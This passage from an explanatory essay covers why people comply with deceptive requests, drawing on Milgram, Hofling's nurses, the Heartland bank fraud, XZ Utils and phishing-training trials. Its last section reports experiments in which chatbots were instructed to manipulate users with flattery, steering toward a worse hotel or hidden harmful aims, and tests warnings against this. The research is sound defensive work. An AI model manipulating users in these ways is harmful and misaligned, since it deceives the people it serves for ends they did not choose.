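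But people who weren't magicians also suspected Shaw and Edwards. Krippner, then a leading parapsychologist, visited in February 1982 with his colleague William Braud, and both visitors concluded that Shaw and Edwards were part of a hoax. Braud had watched through a one-way window as one of them practised with an imaginary thread. One staff member replied that this was habitual play-acting. Another said that people who cheat sometimes have real powers as well, which would mean that no amount of cheating could count against a psychic.

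Randi said he had told Shaw and Edwards to confess if anyone asked whether they worked for him, but the visitors didn't ask them directly. A university spokesman said someone had confronted the pair and they had not owned up, but Shaw and Edwards remember only being told about the rumours.

The researchers in St Louis had let the people they were testing adjust the test, much as the barman in the counterfeit-pen con relied on a pen from the fraudster. In a classroom hoax that Center for Inquiry (1980) describes, students telephoned a supposed telepath to see whether he could name a card, and the instructor told them to ask for a name that encoded the answer. "Mr. Black" meant the two of clubs, because B is the second letter of the alphabet and the k stood for clubs.

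### Audiences who know they are watching a conjuror

Phillips and his staff did not know that their subjects were magicians. The evidence is mixed on whether people who do know this stop believing in psychic powers. Benassi, Singer and Reynolds (1980), in *Occult belief*, had a magician perform in classrooms, sometimes as a psychic and sometimes as a conjuror. Students who thought he was a psychic gave more psychic explanations, but more than half of each group considered such explanations, according to the summary in *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018).

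Lesaffre and colleagues ran three similar studies with 261 psychology students in London. Some students read that the performer, Jon, was a professional magician and that, as far as the researchers knew, the show involved no real psychic skills. The others read that he was a professional psychic. In the first study, he did tricks with cards and keys. In the other two, a performer seemed to contact an audience member's dead relative. The audience member was secretly his accomplice, and she grew more and more emotional.

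What the students had read did not significantly affect how they explained the show, but the type of performance did. Ratings for psychic explanations were about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the performer appeared to contact the dead than when he did ordinary tricks. Of the 261 students, 96 (37%) agreed with both a psychic explanation and a conjuring one.

These results are weaker evidence against disclosure than they seem, because the disclosure itself was weak. Before the students opened their booklets, the experimenter told the whole class that Jon had passed most of the tests of his psychic abilities, scoring well above chance. The students in the magician group then read the opposite, so some may reasonably have believed the experimenter instead. The average psychic rating was also only 3.8, just below the point marked "uncertain", so the typical student was unsure rather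 than convinced. Students' general belief in the paranormal did not change after the show.

In an earlier study by Christine Mohr and colleagues, the description did affect how students explained a simpler trick, and few thought it was paranormal. Disclosure may therefore work less well when the performance is vivid and moving. A later experiment with 419 students in Switzerland, reported by PsyPost, also suggested that a staged contact with the dead is more convincing when it arouses emotion. To separate the effect of emotion from that of a muddled disclosure, an experimenter would have to say plainly, out loud, that the show is a trick.

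### Is it the hypnosis?

Stage hypnosis audiences see only a selected few volunteers. These volunteers seem to lose control in a more extreme way, because they do ridiculous things in front of strangers and sometimes say afterwards that they couldn't help it. But people who walk on stage are already willing to take part, and hypnotists commonly try a few quick suggestions and send the least responsive back to their seats. If 30 of 300 people volunteer and the hypnotist keeps eight, the audience may see all eight obey, although they are less than 3% of the room.

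The volunteers who remain also know how a hypnotised person is supposed to behave, and refusing would spoil the show in public. To test whether a trance adds anything, researchers need to compare hypnotised people with others who face the same expectations and pressure without being hypnotised.

In earlier experiments, hypnotised people had reached for dangerous snakes and thrown acid at an assistant, which most unhypnotised people seemed unwilling to do. *Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) describes a study at the University of Sydney that compared six students who responded deeply to hypnosis with six who didn't respond at all and were asked to fake it. The hypnotist did not know who was faking.

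The experimenter told each student to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible pane of glass protected the students from the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before the last task. The experimenters also tested people who were simply awake, and varied whether the experimenter seemed to expect them to comply.

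| Group | What the experimenter seemed to expect | What the students attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | Compliance | 5 of 6 attempted every task |
| Faking hypnosis | Compliance | 6 of 6 attempted every task |
| Awake | Compliance | 5 of 6 attempted both acid tasks, but 2 of these 5 refused the snake |
| Awake | Refusal | 3 of 6 reached for the snake, and 1 of 6 attempted both acid tasks |

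The sixth hypnotised student became upset on seeing a harmless lizard and never reached the dangerous tasks. When the other five came back awake the next day and the experimenter no longer seemed to expect them to comply, they generally refused. Without the students who were faking hypnosis, these results would have looked like good evidence for its power.

The groups were tiny, and the experimenters admit that they pressed some of the waking students harder than they had intended. Orne and Evans say their results can't settle whether hypnosis could make someone do real harm, but the results show that people will attempt these alarming tasks without hypnosis. The setting seems to have mattered a good deal, since university colleagues who saw the same apparatus outside an experiment refused even to take the coin out of the acid.

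Nearly all the students who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe. They assumed that responsible scientists must have taken precautions, and guessed that someone had removed the snake's venom or that the assistant would duck in time. They were right about the precautions, so they were not knowingly doing something they judged dangerous. A bank employee who releases a strange payment because she assumes the fraud team has already screened it reasons the same way, but the fraud team may never have seen it.

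## Why do trained staff approve requests their rules forbid?

Most of the students who reached for a venomous snake in a Sydney experiment assumed that the experimenters had made it safe. A few years earlier, at Yale University, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had ordered people to do something that most of them apparently believed was hurting a stranger. His participants had no professional training and no rules to break, so later studies of nurses, and some well-documented failures in banking and software, are closer to a gatekeeper's situation.

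### Milgram's experiment

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men, including postal clerks, engineers and teachers, for what he called a study of memory and learning. He paid them $4.50 each and told them they could keep it whatever happened after they arrived. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", who was then strapped into a chair in the next room.

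The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and gave him an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, and one label near the top read "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks were fake, but at 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

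Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that about 1% would reach the maximum.

Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they obeyed, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. When Milgram asked them how painful the last shocks had been, on a 14-point scale, the average answer was 13.4. This looks like mere compliance, since the men showed little sign of having come to think the shocks were right. The design also used incremental commitment, because each switch was only 15 volts above the last and nobody had to agree to 450 volts at the start.

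There are good reasons not to take the 65% too literally. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. Anyone who continued because he thought the shocks were fake was not obeying an order to hurt someone. The paper also notes that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond his four scripted replies.

### The cost of saying no

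Milgram ran many versions of the experiment, and the results varied widely. Haslam and his co-authors pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Standard version, with the learner crying out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
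| The experimenter left and told the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two other "teachers" refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row suggests that few participants wanted to hurt the learner. When two other teachers (both working for Milgram) refused, most participants refused too, even though the experimenter was still in the room urging them on. Their refusal may have helped by showing that a person could walk out and by making the danger look more real.

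Milgram thought participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they defied the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis that sorted versions of his experiment by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.61% of participants continued to the end when it did, compared with 11.25% when it didn't. The versions also differed in other ways, and participants who could stop without a clash were often under weaker orders. Still, the large gap fits the idea that people will do a good deal to avoid an awkward scene.

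Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a shortened version in Poland that ended at 150 volts. They told participants at least three times, including in writing, that they could leave and keep their pay. In the standard condition, 36 of 40 people still pressed every switch. All of Milgram's original 40 had passed 150 volts too, so this doesn't mean that people have become more obedient. It does show that people can know they may refuse and still find it hard to do so in front of a professor.

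In the other condition, participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, and 31 of 40 pressed every switch. The difference between 36 and 31 could easily be due to chance, although the experimenter had to prod the second group significantly more often.

### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

Nurses are gatekeepers for the drugs on their ward, and they have training and written rules. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses without their knowledge. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label.

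The nurses had several other reasons to refuse. None had met Dr Smith, the hospital did not allow medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set off to give the dose. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took one.

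In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Many had therefore skipped a check or trusted someone who seemed to know more, rather than knowingly obeying a dangerous order.

The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. If staff break a rule every week, a request to break it again doesn't look like a warning sign. A nurse who insisted on the rule would also be starting an argument with a doctor over something her colleagues routinely did.

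Hofling's team described the same call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison can't measure how far people overrate themselves, because these were different people, mostly students, who had no real caller to answer and nothing at stake. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on staff who say they would never fall for such a call.

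In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a version closer to everyday practice. They telephoned 18 nurses under the name of a doctor the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 started preparing to give the overdose.

The samples are small, but a drop from 95% to 11% is far too large to be luck. It is harder to tell which change caused it. Knowing the drug probably helped a lot, because a nurse who has often given Valium can spot a wrong dose without studying the label and has less reason to assume the doctor knows something she doesn't. Knowing the doctor's name seems a less likely cause, since a familiar name should make an order more believable, though it also gives the nurse someone to ring back.

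Consultation could help even a nurse who has already spotted the overdose. A colleague can confirm that the order is wrong, and support makes it easier to refuse, as it did for Milgram's participants when others refused first. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the lower compliance to the chance to talk to others. That is plausible, but Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the chance to consult all at once, so their study can't show how much each change mattered. Hospitals may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

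### Heartland Tri-State Bank

Heartland Tri-State Bank's employees had written limits, a rule requiring more than one person to process a payment, and a duty to report suspicious activity. The bank's chief executive, Shan Hanes, who had apparently fallen for a long cryptocurrency fraud, still got them to send his transfers. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) found that he initiated ten transfers totalling about $47.1 million between 30 May and 7 July 2023. That was about a third of the bank's assets and more than three times its capital.

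Hanes's ten transfers should have looked strange. They ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, while only one of the 16 transfers the bank sent in April 2022 was above $1 million. The requests also named a cryptocurrency platform, although the bank mainly lent to farmers.

Until 24 June 2023, employees had a daily limit of $5 million per sender. They processed seven of the transfers in that period, and three exceeded the limit by between $1.7 million and $5.3 million. On 24 June the board approved a new policy that cut the limit to $3 million and required dual control, meaning that no one could complete a transfer alone. All three remaining transfers exceeded the new limit by between $300,000 and $5 million.

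According to the inspector general, the employees followed the dual control rule, but the people who approved the transfers were all Hanes's subordinates. If two employees each have a 70% chance of refusing a bad transfer and judge it independently, both will approve it only 9% of the time. The second approval adds almost no protection if both employees just ask whether the boss wants the transfer.

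The reporting rule had a similar weakness. Engen (2025), in *Victim or Perpetrator?*, reports that the chief financial officer signed off on eight of the transfers. The CFO was also a director and the officer responsible for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities. Reporting Hanes would have meant reporting payments that the officer had approved. The bank filed its first report on 24 July, more than two weeks after the last transfer.

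The inspector general blamed the employees' silence partly on Hanes's dominance. Hanes had worked at Heartland and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders, and held leadership roles in a town of about 2,000 people. An employee who opposed him risked trouble both at work and in town.

This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes largely from Federal Reserve staff, who said employees *may* have been hesitant, and not from the employees themselves. The inspector general also thought the employees knew too little about cryptocurrency fraud. Some people may have believed Hanes. Jim Tucker, a director, told Engen that one unusually large transfer came with a plausible story about helping a young borrower. An outsider can't easily tell whether an employee who approved a transfer feared Hanes or trusted him.

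Dominant chief executives are common in small banks, most of which don't fail. Examiners described Hanes as dominant in 2017 and 2022, and they rated the bank's controls as adequate at every examination in between. They were right that the bank had suitable policies, but those policies worked only if employees were willing to enforce them against him.

People outside Hanes's chain of command were better at refusing. On 5 July he asked Brian Mitchell, a farmer and one of the bank's biggest clients, for a $12 million loan, and showed him an account that seemed to hold $40 million. Mitchell said no. When he heard the following week that Hanes had wired out $12.4 million of the bank's money in three days, he alerted a director. Hanes then asked the board to borrow another $18 million to rescue the investment, and the directors unanimously refused. But Mitchell and the directors had advantages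 the employees lacked. Mitchell would have been risking his own money, and the directors knew what Hanes had done by the time they voted.

The authorities closed the bank on 28 July. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 293 months in prison, according to the FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison*. It reports 11 transfers instead of ten, but gives the same total.

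### Pressure from strangers

Nobody had authority over Lasse Collin, the longtime maintainer of XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool used in many Linux systems. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes him as the lone unpaid engineer in charge. In 2024 it emerged that someone had hidden a backdoor, a secret means of access, in the program. The code came from an account under the name Jia Tan, which had been sending Collin useful changes since 2021.

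Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows how the pressure on Collin grew. In spring 2022, people who had never appeared on the project's mailing list began to complain that he was too slow. On 19 May he apologised, writing that his resources were "too limited" and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June one critic wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. When Collin mentioned his mental health, one person expressed sympathy and then said that "the community desires more", according to DEV Community.

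According to The Intercept (2024), Collin eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer, able to add code without anyone's approval. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* concludes that the complaints persuaded him. They probably contributed, but he was already considering a bigger role for Jia Tan in May, so the harsher messages in June may only have sped up his decision.

Many people assume the critics and Jia Tan were working together, though BTW Media cautions that the public record doesn't prove that one person or group controlled all the accounts. If they were working together, the same people were telling Collin about a problem and offering him the solution.

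Collin, unlike the nurses and the bank employees, broke no rule, because he was entitled to choose his own co-maintainer. The choice was also sensible given what he knew. He was overworked, someone who had done good work for months was willing to help, and a second maintainer would normally make a project safer.

Help-desk staff also deal with strangers, and their rules usually require them to check who is calling. In 2025 Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleged that a caller posing as an employee had persuaded help-desk staff to reset passwords without verifying his identity, and it put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

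If Clorox's account is right, the caller succeeded without any power over the staff. A help desk exists to get people back to work, and nearly everyone who calls one is genuine. An agent who insists on checking identity will usually delay an honest caller, so skipping the check can feel like good service.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Authority of the person asking | Workload | Cost of refusing | Chance to consult | Independent check |
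|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling's nurses | An unknown "doctor" | Night duty, urgent request | An annoyed doctor | Nobody available to ask | None before the drug reached the patient, apart from the hidden observer |
| Rank and Jacobson's nurses | A doctor they knew | Not reported | Probably similar | Free to ask colleagues | Colleagues, if asked |
| Heartland's employees | Their chief executive | Not reported | Conflict with a powerful boss | Mostly other subordinates | The reporting officer had approved most of the transfers |
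| XZ Utils | None | One unpaid volunteer | More public complaints | No co-maintainer | None required for the new maintainer's code |
| Help desk, as Clorox alleges | None | Not reported | Delaying a colleague | Not reported | An identity check that staff skipped |

Collin's critics and the help-desk caller could make refusal unpleasant without having any authority, so authority clearly isn't necessary. Someone with some real authority can have the same effect even when their claim to it is weak. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of trainee doctors in a simulated obstetric case, a more senior trainee played a supervisor who endorsed a wrong decision. The participants knew her, but one still gave "she's a staff" as the reason for not challenging her.

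The evidence on workload is mixed. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses described checking doctors' orders in pairs, a habit that sometimes lapsed on busy wards. But Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, found something different among 59 Canadian students. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. The students had practised speaking up in this kind of emergency about two weeks earlier. Thirty-eight challenged the doctor directly and 21 did not.

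To increase the mental load on some of the students, the researchers had another actor play the patient's distraught sister. These students challenged the doctor more often than the others did. But the sister probably did more than distract them, because she questioned the doctor and was visibly worried about the patient. She may have made the students feel less alone in their doubts, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of mental load.

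Having colleagues nearby is not enough either. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams during a simulated emergency with a child. Half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged one another poorly and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically. Asking a colleague for advice does little to help a nurse if the colleague is just as reluctant to contradict the doctor.

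The hospital studies count everyone who received the order, including those who refused, so they show how often staff complied. We know about Heartland, XZ Utils and the Clorox attack only because the request succeeded, so those cases show how a rule can fail, but not how often.

At both Heartland and XZ Utils, someone with no part in the approvals helped expose the problem. Mitchell alerted the director, and Andres Freund, a software engineer who didn't work on XZ Utils, found the backdoor while investigating why some logins had become slow. Both were too late to stop the approvals. Hanes had already sent his last transfer, and the altered code had reached test versions of several Linux systems.

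## Does warning or training people protect them?

Nobody told Hofling's nurses or Heartland's employees that someone was about to ask them for something they should refuse. A warning might have helped them, or training in what such requests look like. Older experiments suggest that both can work, but in workplaces, where a deceptive request is one email among many, the benefits have usually been small.

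### Older experiments on forewarning

In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments in which researchers warned some people to expect a persuasive message. If the subject was important to them and would affect them soon, warned people reinforced their own opinions and resisted. They also resisted once they had received the message. But if they cared less about the subject, the warning made them agree more with the other side before they had heard its case. Wood and Quinn think a warning can threaten a person's self-image as well as her opinions. Someone with no strong opinion to defend may prefer to change her mind early, so that nobody seems to have talked her into it.

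A warning may do little for gatekeepers who consider their own rules unimportant. A bank employee who thinks the call-back rule prevents fraud will probably prepare to defend it, but one who thinks it is a formality has less reason to. Wood and Quinn also measured attitudes, and an employee can release a payment without changing her opinion of it.

Forewarning and similar treatments have a moderate effect on average. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis that put the effect at 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the average person who got the treatment would be more resistant than about 64% to 67% of those who didn't.

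Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested training against deceptive advertisements. After the training, advertisements that misused authority persuaded people less, but those that used it legitimately persuaded them more, so the training hadn't made people suspicious of everything. In a second study, the resistance lasted, extended to new advertisements and appeared outside the laboratory. It was strongest in a third study, where the researchers also dispelled people's belief that they couldn't be deceived. They concluded that, to resist, people need to see that someone is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that they personally are vulnerable to it.

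Many people don't believe they are vulnerable to manipulation. Nearly all the nurses and students who only heard about Hofling's telephone call said they would refuse the order, and innocent suspects often think the *Miranda* warning is meant for someone else. A course that only describes manipulators' tactics might not change that belief.

### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to make people click a link, open a file or give up a password. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. These exercises record who falls for the email and who doesn't.

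In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed such a programme at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent more than 19,500 employees one email a month, using ten different emails in total. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups of similar size. Those in four groups saw a lesson if they clicked, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

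Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8% to 12.0%. The effect is statistically clear, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Training barely helped with the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% of people in the trained groups.

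An attacker may need only one person to click. If 20 employees get the same phishing email and decide independently, reducing each one's chance of clicking from 13.8% to 12.0% lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95% to 92%.

More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who didn't click got no lesson that month. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. The trial therefore measures the programme as employers usually run it, and doesn't show how much a careful reader would learn.

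Among employees whose lessons asked them questions, those who finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who finished none. The finishers may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a lesson without questions did no better than those who closed it. But answering a series of questions takes more patience than scrolling down a page, so different kinds of people may have finished the two kinds of lesson.

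Employees also had to take an online security course every year, but those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The firm gave nearly all of them a compulsory course, then sent each person one imitation phishing email. The course consisted of videos and a quiz, and some employees also practised on sample emails. Of the employees who had taken a course, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. The email's difficulty again made a clear difference, with click rates of 7.0% for emails that were easy to spot and 15.0% for hard ones.

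The title overstates the evidence. The control group had only 462 people because the firm needed most employees to complete their annual training on time, so training could plausibly have changed the click rate by anything from a drop of about two percentage points to a rise of about three and a half. That range includes the small benefit found in San Diego. Some evidence also suggested that training helped with the hardest emails, but that comparison probably included fewer than 200 untrained people.

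Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better result from 20 companies in one European group. During 2024 the companies sent more than 1,300 employees up to ten imitation emails each. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

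| Trial | Who had no training | What the training was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A random fifth of employees | A lesson after clicking, which people could close | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | 462 randomly chosen employees | A compulsory course before the test | 9.8% of untrained and 10.5% of trained employees clicked |
| Tóth and colleagues | Nobody, apart from a first round of emails before the lessons began | Compulsory lessons after mistakes, plus general courses | Success rate fell from 8.5% to 4.2% |

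The compulsory lessons may explain the European result, since most employees in San Diego closed theirs. But without an untrained group, we can't tell how far the rate would have fallen anyway. The emails ranged from one that fooled 36% of recipients to two that fooled nobody, so later months may have had weaker ones. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Hiring also affected the results, because new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during recruitment periods but made about a quarter of the mistakes.

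Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. This could be due to chance rather than learning. If employees learned nothing and each had a 5.1% chance (the study's average) of falling for each of ten emails, about 78% of those who fell for one would never fall for another.

In a review of more than a dozen studies, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 Harvard study of over 5,400 healthcare employees. Those who had clicked on at least five imitation phishing emails had to take extra training, which made no substantial difference to their click rates.

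The San Diego trial deserves the most weight because it had a large random control group and tested everyone repeatedly. It suggests that ordinary phishing training has a small benefit. A strict programme like the European one may work better, but only a trial with an untrained group could show that.

### Warnings about manipulative AI advice

Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings given to people while a chatbot was trying to steer them. In one, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or claiming to have human memories, at ten fixed points. After each one, the participant had to make a choice. For example, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower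 ratings than the alternative.

Some participants got prebunking, which means teaching people about manipulation tactics before they encounter them. They read a briefing on five tactics, and half also had to write an example. Others got just-in-time warnings, which appear when a suspect message does. An animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the chatbot's message. Half of this group could dismiss the warning, and the other half had to type a reply before continuing.

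| Group (30 people each) | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages that participants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Prebunking, briefing only | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Prebunking, briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Just-in-time warning, dismissible | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Just-in-time warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no warning. Half of the people without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the required reply to work best. They suggest that writing it may have used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

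The experiment does not show that prebunking failed. Both prebunking groups complied less than the group without a warning, and they did not differ significantly from the group with dismissible warnings. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also had little reason to be careful, since nobody had to pay for the hotel.

Smith and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of the participants, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the exact words,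 the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without the warnings, they moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With the warnings, they moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some participants may have reported less change because the notice made it obvious that they weren't supposed to believe the chatbot.

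The warnings also had an advantage they would rarely have in practice, because the chatbot planned each tactic before it replied and the system took its labels directly from that plan. When the researchers tried software that read only the conversation, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% result therefore applies to warnings based on the manipulator's own plans, and a system that had to guess from the text would probably do worse.

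Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also put people off good advice. AI Watchdog can't show this either, because its compliance figures cover only the choices that followed manipulation.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

In AI Watchdog, dismissible warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages. Those who got dismissible warnings flagged about as few as those who got no warning, and afterwards they were no more likely to say manipulation had been present. People who got prebunking flagged somewhat more, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

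Flagging is an imperfect measure of recognition, since a person may notice flattery and not bother to flag it. But other research supports the same conclusion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which prebunking helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies found clear improvements in security knowledge and attitudes, but minimal changes in behaviour.

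One reason is that a person can recognize manipulation without knowing what to do next. Someone who learns that a claim is false can replace it with the correct one, but someone who learns that her adviser is manipulative still has to decide where to put her money, and some of the advice may be sound. Participants in AI Watchdog complied least often when the chatbot promoted one of two named options (29.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% after flattery), perhaps because the other option was an obvious alternative. These choices differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

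Resisting manipulation can also be socially harder than recognising it, as it was for Milgram's distressed but obedient participants. People rarely confronted even a chatbot, which nobody needs to be polite to. In the conversations with warnings, Smith and colleagues found that 40.5% of users' messages carried on without any resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who carried on more often also moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

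People can also resist manipulation without recognising it. A bank employee who calls every customer back before releasing a large payment will stop some frauds that she never suspected. Testing her ability to spot a suspicious call would not measure this protection. An employee who gets full marks on a fraud quiz may still give in to an angry caller, so employers need to test behaviour as well as knowledge.

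### General or specific, early or immediate?

A general warning describes what manipulators tend to do, while a specific one identifies a particular message. In principle, specific warnings should help more because people don't have to work out whether the warning applies to them. But in San Diego, lessons about the email someone had just clicked on did no better overall than general advice. The next email usually looked different from the one in the lesson.

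Early warnings give people time to prepare, but people can forget them. Cybersecurity Dive cites a study in which people were still better at spotting fraudulent emails four months after training, but not after six. It also reports that researchers at ETH Zurich attributed most of the benefit of phishing training to regular reminders and little to the content of the lessons.

A reminder just before the attack might combine both advantages. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested this at a large Norwegian hospital. They sent staff a questionnaire. For a random half, it included a message meant to make them uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. All staff then got an imitation phishing email. Of those who had seen the message, 14 of 32 clicked (44%), compared with 22 of 34 (65%) who had answered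 the questionnaire without it. The groups were very small, and the study's main statistical test found no significant effect.

The AI Watchdog results don't show whether timing or detail matters more. The prebunking was early and general, while the just-in-time warnings were immediate and specific, so either difference could explain the lower compliance. Separating the two would require two more groups, one given an early warning about a specific message and the other an immediate but general reminder. Combining prebunking with just-in-time warnings also seems worth testing, since prebunking might help people recognise tactics and the warnings might help them act.

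A manipulator can weaken even a specific warning by predicting it, as fraudsters do when they tell victims that their bank will object. Good advice also doesn't help until people follow it, and the Project Alpha researchers were slow to follow James Randi's.

### The costs of warning people

False alarms are hard to avoid. In AI Watchdog, people who could dismiss the warnings saw an average of about 13 alerts, four of them where the researchers had planned no manipulation. That is tolerable when ten of the chatbot's 28 messages are meant to be manipulative. But if only one message in 100 were manipulative and the software made errors at the same rate, it would correctly flag about nine messages out of 1,000 and wrongly flag more than 220. Only about one alert in 27 would be genuine. The real figure might be better, because an honest chatbot would probably set off fewer false alarms than one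 told to manipulate. Still, a person who sees mostly false alarms has good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

People also get used to accurate warnings (psychologists call this habituation), and Anthropic's testers seem to have got used to approval prompts in the same way. Smith and colleagues tried to limit habituation by interrupting people only once and leaving later explanations optional. In early interviews, people had largely ignored a more detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less likely to disregard warnings that appear between tasks, and that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. Neither AI experiment lasted long enough to show whether its warnings would still work after a month of daily use.

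Training can also damage trust between employees and their employer. CREST's *Phishing your staff* concludes that imitation phishing has some training benefits, but that certain kinds can harm people's wellbeing. Fear of punishment can make employees resentful and stop them from reporting real incidents. Those reports could give a security team time to block an attack. Rozema and Davis examined 17 imitation emails that some employees had clicked on and others had reported, and for nine of them the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour.

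## Can AI systems create the same conditions?

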